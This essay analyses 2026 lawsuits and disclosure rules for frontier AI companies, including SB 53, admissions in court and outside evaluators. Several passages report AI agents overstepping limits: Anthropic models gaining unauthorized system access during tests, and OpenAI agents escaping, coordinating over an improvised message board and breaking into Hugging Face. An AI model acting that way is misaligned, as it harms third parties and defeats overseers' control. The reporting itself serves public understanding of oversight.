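The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day the suit was filed. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The law doesn't let private plaintiffs collect damages, so they have no such claim to settle in exchange for silence, though the companies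 could still offer to change their conduct.

No defendant had filed a response by the day after the suit. Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI did respond earlier, after Florida asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The company said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards.

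The nonprofits will find it much easier to show that AI is risky than to win the orders they seek. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of control problems persuasive, but objects that they treat not fully understanding a system as being unable to control it. He argues that people don't fully understand aircraft or medicines either, yet society manages the risks. The comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because regulators must approve new aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them.

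The companies can also argue that a single state judge shouldn't decide national technology policy. California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to settle complex economic questions. The legislature has also considered frontier AI, and in SB 53 it required disclosure but not a freeze.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division are also defending against September's antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They therefore have to be careful how they describe their own caution.

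### What an admission does in court

Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof, but a plaintiff may generally use the defendant's own statements against it. A statement counts as the defendant's own only if the person making it was speaking for the defendant or about work done for it. Altman's 2015 remarks therefore aren't admissions by OpenAI, which didn't exist yet. Anthropic's prospectus is much better evidence, because the company wrote it, its officers signed it, and the law penalizes material falsehoods in it.

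An admission is most useful for proving knowledge. When ten California cities and counties sued paint makers over lead, they had to prove that the companies promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing the hazard. They relied on records going back to the early twentieth century, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld much of the judgment. Plaintiffs suing AI companies can start with what the companies have already admitted knowing. In an injury suit, such an admission could also help show a conscious disregard for safety, which California requires for punitive damages.

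Still, knowing that AI might someday be catastrophic is different from knowing that a product has a specific defect. A family suing over a chatbot needs evidence of what the company knew about that chatbot and its effect on teenagers, and an interview about the risk of extinction won't provide it.

When a company admits a danger, fraud is harder to prove, because a plaintiff must show that the company misled people and usually that the plaintiff relied on the deception. California's supreme court ruled in 2009 that even under the state's Unfair Competition Law, smokers who brought a class action over deceptive advertising had to show that they themselves had relied on it. An investor who bought Anthropic shares after receiving 93 pages of warnings would struggle to claim that the company hid the danger.

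A warning can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived an investors' suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had left its standard warnings about data security unchanged after discovering that a bug had exposed users' data. Anthropic has disclosed at least some incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

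Companies can also use warnings as a defense. Once cigarette packs carried warnings, tobacco companies told juries that smokers had chosen the risk. An AI company could likewise argue that a business chose the risk when it let an agent work freely on its files. The defense should fail against outsiders who never used the product, such as the owner of a hacked server. A parent who has read a warning about extinction also hasn't been warned that a chatbot may discuss suicide with a child.

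### What may still be hidden

The public can remain unaware of much about an incident that a company has openly acknowledged, as the case of OpenAI's escaped agents shows. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it without knowing who was responsible. Reporters, including Stimson (2026) in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, found that OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack for days. It told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

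Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI told Reuters its story contained "several inaccuracies" without identifying them. In its first public account, OpenAI said that its security team had noticed unusual activity, but did not say when.

OpenAI published a fuller account, a 37-page report, on August 26. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool had alerted the company to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents had also entered the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

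OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to analyze the incident, and they published 91 pages the same day. But OpenAI had limited their review to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore left out the June 27 decision and the days before OpenAI told Hugging Face, which probably matter most for deciding whether the company was careless.

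OpenAI didn't conceal what it knew the way tobacco companies did. It published damaging facts within two months, and in mid-July it couldn't have hidden something it hadn't noticed. But the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue. California could ask them about that under oath in its suit over the attack.

The incident also shows a limit of discovery. Tobacco scientists wrote down what they knew, so lawyers could find it in the companies' files. Anthropic told investors that its AI systems may come to work faster than human reviewers can monitor them. If nobody at the company sees an event, there will be no memo about it for lawyers to demand.

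Test results are easier to hide. Developers usually publish safety tests when they release a model, but they largely decide which tests to run and how much detail to give. A company can also use a model internally for months before the public knows it exists.

The public statements reveal little about how much time safety work gets. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people who had done the testing, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. A company might test faster because its tools have improved, so the internal schedules and any objections to them would be much better evidence than the number of days.

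Lobbying can differ from public statements too. In June 2023, after Altman had spent weeks publicly calling for regulation, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category in its AI Act. This doesn't prove hypocrisy, because a company can want rules and still dislike a particular draft. Time got the lobbying documents from the European Commission through a public records request, which shows that reporters can sometimes get such papers from the government that received them.

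The gap between what AI companies know and what they say publicly may be widest for the products people use now. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called its products a threat to publishers while the company was denying that they harmed the market for news. Florida and other states say that OpenAI also misrepresented ChatGPT's safety for children. An executive who warns about superintelligence has admitted nothing about either subject, and may draw attention away from both.

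### What companies already have to disclose

Tobacco companies had no general duty to publish their safety research in the 1950s. California's SB 53, however, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

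A published framework gives the public something specific to check a company against. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic could face a state penalty for breaking a promise in the compliance framework. Breaking one in the Responsible Scaling Policy would mostly damage its credibility, unless a court found the promise deceptive.

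The incident reports are less useful to outsiders. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and the emergency office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

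Companies may also redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A plaintiff in a later lawsuit could ask for that text in discovery.

Government investigators can demand more. Bot Mutiny links to reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents in October 2026, and that the EU's AI Office has asked both companies for information. The commission must keep most of what it obtains confidential, so the public might see only what ends up in a complaint.

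Outside evaluators now work inside two of the companies. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

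These evaluators can examine models while the companies are still using them, which no plaintiff has managed. But they have access because the companies agreed to it. They can't compel testimony, and a company that dislikes their findings could narrow the scope of the next review. OpenAI set the dates for the July review. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29 calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes.

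### Candor, marketing or habituation

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "unusually candid". The strongest support for that view is the detail about break-ins by its models, which is unlikely to attract customers. But securities law also rewards candor. A company can be liable to investors for leaving out a material risk, and it faces almost no penalty for including an unnecessary one. The length of the warnings is therefore a poor measure of honesty.

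Ortutay suggests a commercial motive, calling the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential Anthropic's "main selling point". Warning that a product might end civilization also advertises its power, and Anthropic tries to win business customers by presenting itself as the careful developer. The State of AI, a commentary site, accepts that such talk has been good for Anthropic but doubts that the company's researchers staged their September warnings for the share offering. Executives can believe a warning and profit from it, so evidence that it helped sales doesn't show that it was insincere.

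Repeated warnings may also make the danger seem normal. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied Anthropic's prospectus before it appeared, listing the collapse of civilization alongside the lack of a good credit rating. The real prospectus similarly warned that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and that this could adversely affect its business. The offering still succeeded, and the shares rose 17% on their first day, the Associated Press reported.

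Investors may have thought catastrophe unlikely, or reasoned that if it happened their shares would hardly matter. The public warnings can't settle which of the three readings is right, because executives would say much the same things under each. Their decisions would differ, however. If they mean what they say, the company's files should contain records of launches it delayed or training runs it stopped because of the danger. OpenAI's pause may be one example, but the company announced it only after Florida had gone to court, and nobody outside has seen the records of how it decided.
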